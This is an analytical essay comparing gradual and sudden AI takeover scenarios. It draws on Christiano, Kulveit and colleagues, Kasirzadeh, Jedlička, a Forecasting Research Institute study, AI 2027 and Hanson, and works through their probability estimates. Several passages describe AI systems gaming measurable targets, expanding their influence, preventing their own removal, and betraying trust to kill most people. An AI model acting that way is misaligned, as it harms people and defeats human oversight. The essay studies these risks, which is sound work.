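In a gradual transition, AI comes to run the world over years or generations without a sudden seizure of power, and it could displace people slowly, as humans did many large animals. Many estimates of AI risk combine this possibility with a sudden attack. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The group that expects extinction or permanent disempowerment includes both people who fear a surprise takeover by a single system and people who expect AI to replace humans bit by bit in the economy, politics and society. Anyone who quotes a figure from that group as the chance of a robot attack may mostly be quoting the chance of a much slower transition.

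### Handing over the work

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote one of the best-known accounts, *What failure looks like*. He thinks the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone, is probably wrong. In one of his alternatives, which he calls "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes society much better at getting whatever it can measure, which often differs from what people want. An AI told to reduce reported crime, for example, could do so by making crimes harder to report. If this happened in companies, schools and governments, the official figures could keep improving while life got worse.

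His other story ends "with a bang". Training can produce systems that try to expand their own influence, much as competition does in an economy or an ecosystem. These systems could gradually come to dominate and then cause sudden breakdowns.

People might be unable to reverse either process. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagines 100 billion AI "employees" doing the world's work. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to remove them. Today's AI has a reason to keep people alive because it depends on human technicians, but the AIs in Christiano's scenario may have no such reason.

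### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route that does not require any AI to seek power. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even harmful ideologies need living followers, which limits how much damage they can do before they die out.

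AI could remove all of these limits. If it did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers. They would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what workers need. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could neglect its citizens without losing revenue, as some governments funded by oil already do. Automated soldiers might obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers can refuse. Ideas could spread from one AI to another without benefiting anyone.

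People might notice and still fail to stop it, because any company or country that insisted that humans make its decisions would fall behind its competitors. Repairing one institution could also weaken another. For instance, if the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, people would come to rely on the state for money just as it stopped needing them.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence while becoming richer than ever, which they call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of a similar route, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and people can't pay for what they need to survive.

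The argument is strongest on lost influence, where it applies even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. The step from lost influence to starvation is weaker, because feeding everyone would take only a small share of such a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues say extinction is plausible but give no probability for it. The one-year limit also has no clear starting point here, because no AI would ever openly attack human control.

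### Slow damage and a fast collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and usually caused by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake news and videos have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Governments can't coordinate a response because they are dealing with crises at home and few people trust them.

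The damage in this story takes about 15 years, but many of the deaths could come within months of the blackout. The story still wouldn't fit the one-year scenario, because no AI ends up in control.

One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach every country quickly, but the world economy recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

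### The missing resistance

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both of these accounts describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down. People appear in them mostly as onlookers, although new technology has often provoked revolt. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI.

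Jedlička thinks society could split between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost work or freedom because of it. The outcome would probably vary by region, since Europe has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate. He also suggests that the mere expectation of superhuman AI could cause an upheaval large enough to redirect or stop its development. He calls this a "social singularity".

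The criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider revolt and argue that a state with AI surveillance and automated security forces might predict unrest and shut it down. The historical cases are also better evidence that people would resist than that they would win. Nineteenth-century machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived.

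If he is right, a smooth transition is less likely and other futures are more likely. In some of them, people would slow AI down or ban it. In others, they would end up in open conflict with AI systems that already ran much of the economy. Fear of resistance is the clearest reason an AI could have for killing people quickly, so taking resistance into account could raise the estimated probability of the one-year scenario.

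### Christiano's figures

In 2023 Christiano published a set of estimates that separates death from other losses better than most. They use "powerful AI", meaning AI good enough to make human labour obsolete, as a starting point:

- He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. This consists of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build, and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those AIs build later.
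- He gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI. Takeover accounts for 11 points of this, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, account for 9.
- He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years.

By "most" he meant more than half, the same threshold as in the one-year scenario. His figures fit together like this:

| | Most people die within ten years | Most people are still alive | Total |
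|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No takeover | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

The 15% covers futures in which people damage their prospects in some other way, for example by creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments they can't undo.

Christiano puts the chance of an irreversible loss at 46%. Outcomes in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI make up 26 of those 46 points, or 57%. A takeover that kills most people within the decade makes up only 24% of the total, so most of the risk he describes does not involve robots hunting survivors.

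Even the 11% covers more than the one-year scenario. It includes cases where an AI gains control two years after powerful AI arrives and lets people die off over the next eight. Christiano also counts as takeover any world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people, even if people handed over control without a fight.

The 11% is therefore roughly an upper limit on the probability of the one-year scenario. A takeover could come after the ten years, but Christiano says almost all of his takeover probability falls within them. The one-year scenario would have a probability of about 0.6% if 5% of the cases behind the 11% involved mass death within a year of the first open act, and about 10% if 95% did.

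Christiano says these numbers have about half a significant figure, and that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Only the 15% estimate has much to do with his job, and he advises people not to defer even to that.

### Sceptics and worriers

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, is the source of the 0.12% and 20% estimates of AI-caused catastrophe that sceptics and worried participants gave for this century. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues also asked them about slower and less deadly outcomes. They recruited the 22 participants, who held strongly opposed views, in the spring of 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related risks. The 11 worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

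The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates barely converged. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

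All these figures are for an "existential catastrophe", which the study defined strictly as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition excludes a world in which AI permanently ruled eight billion comfortable people, and a one-year scenario in which 60% of people died and the rest eventually rebuilt.

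The researchers then asked about a broader set of harms caused by AI or its misuse, including extinction, a halving of the human population, and average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Outcome | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Any of the broader harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the broader harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

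Measured as a ratio, most of the gap between the groups closed when the outcome was broadened, even before the period got longer. But in percentage points, the gap grew from 20 to 27 and then shrank to 10.

The groups also expected the harm at different times. The worried participants gave 35% for the period before 2100, 3% for the following century and 1% for the rest of the thousand years. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (The sceptics' figures add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

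Despite this agreement about the distant future, the two groups differed widely on whether AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100. The worried group's median probability was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. Many sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone in a short time, and some doubted that robots would be good enough this century. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450, with three of the 11 answering "never".

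The study had 11 people in each group, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show what forecasters in general believe. Forecasts for a thousand years ahead are also little more than impressions. The study is more useful as a warning that the wording of the question matters, because the same sceptics could truthfully report a risk of 0.12% or 30%.

### How to count AI 2027

The ending of AI 2027 in which the race continues is partly gradual and partly sudden. People willingly hand over power to a misaligned AI for more than two years, and then in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone. The AI first wins the trust of the American government, which lets it fill special economic zones with robot factories. It then arranges a peace deal with its Chinese counterpart. The world of 2029 has many of the things that Kulveit and colleagues describe, such as a booming economy, disappearing jobs and politicians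 who rely on AI advice.

Forecasters would call this scenario gradual or sudden depending on whether they classify disasters by how AI gained power or by how people died. It still counts as a one-year scenario, even though people hand over power willingly, because the AI breaks its agreement with them.

The safest method is to ask two separate questions: how did AI gain power, and how quickly did people die? Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI gains power through a willing handover in 90 of 1,000 futures, and kills most people within a year in 50. If 20 futures are on both lists, like AI 2027, the chance of at least one of the two events is

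9% + 5% − 2% = 12%.

Simply adding the two would give 14%. It would be the same mistake to add Christiano's 22% for takeover and 20% for mass death to get 42%. Each figure includes the 11% chance that both happen, so the chance of at least one is 31%.

In the mixed case, a slow handover can make a fast attack easier, because people may already have built the robots the AI needs. So evidence that AI is spreading peacefully through the economy is not by itself evidence against the one-year scenario.

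### Comparing the probabilities fairly

Two probabilities are comparable only if they cover the same period, starting from the same point. A deadline of 2040 leaves enough time for a sudden attack but probably not for a change that takes generations, so short deadlines make gradual transitions look unlikely. Vitalik Buterin has put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so fairly quick extinction makes up at least three-quarters of his p(doom). For Christiano, scenarios in which most people die within ten years of powerful AI's arrival make up at most 43% of the probability of irreversible loss. Part of that difference may come from the deadlines. If powerful AI arrived in 2045 and killed everyone in 2054, the deaths would fall within Christiano's ten years but after Buterin's date.

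The estimates also have to be based on the same assumptions about what people do. Christiano's 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build already accounts for the efforts he expects people to make to prevent it. He would raise it to about 50% if nobody made any effort, and he thought the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80% to 90% if that neglect continued indefinitely. Arguments for gradual disempowerment are often about what happens if nobody intervenes. Comparing a figure on that basis with a figure for a sudden attack that accounts for expected prevention efforts would make the slow transition look more likely than it is.

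Slow processes also face more interruptions. Suppose a gradual transition takes 40 years and has a 60% chance of finishing if nothing gets in the way. If there is also a 1% chance each year that a sudden catastrophe ends it, the chance that it finishes falls to

0.60 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 40%.

The two risks therefore can't simply be estimated separately and added, because each changes how much room is left for the other.

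### Whether peaceful replacement would be a loss

Robin Hanson expects that descendants very different from us will eventually replace us, and he is willing to count AIs among them. He argues that every generation loses control to successors whose values it might dislike, and that rapid change would make our distant descendants strange to us even without AI. He therefore sees much of the fear of AI as a fear of the future in general.

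Replacement of this kind does not require violence. If each human generation were three-quarters the size of the last, today's population of 8.2 billion would fall to about 460 million after ten generations. AI could take over people's work as the population fell.

Hanson's comparison is a good reply to anyone who objects only to being outlived by something different. It is weaker if the AIs have no experiences, because then nobody would be left to enjoy the world. It also doesn't justify killing people alive now, whatever replaces them.

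Some participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study did not think it would necessarily be bad for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether displacement included people deferring to AI advisers that truly represent their interests, slowly enhancing themselves until they become AIs, or carefully choosing AI successors that share their values. All three might count as the end of human control, but many people would welcome at least one of them.

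More evidence about AI may not settle the disagreement over whether AIs would be worthy successors. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. When guests disagreed about existential risk, they mostly differed over forecasts and cause and effect. When they disagreed about AI companions, values and definitions of genuine human connection mattered much more. The question of worthy successors is closer to the one about companions.

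A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of peaceful replacement first and decide separately how bad it would be. Suppose two people both give a 5% chance to the one-year scenario and a 30% chance to peaceful replacement. One thinks half of the peaceful replacements would be terrible and reports a p(doom) of 20%. The other thinks none would be and reports 5%, even though they agree on how likely each scenario is.
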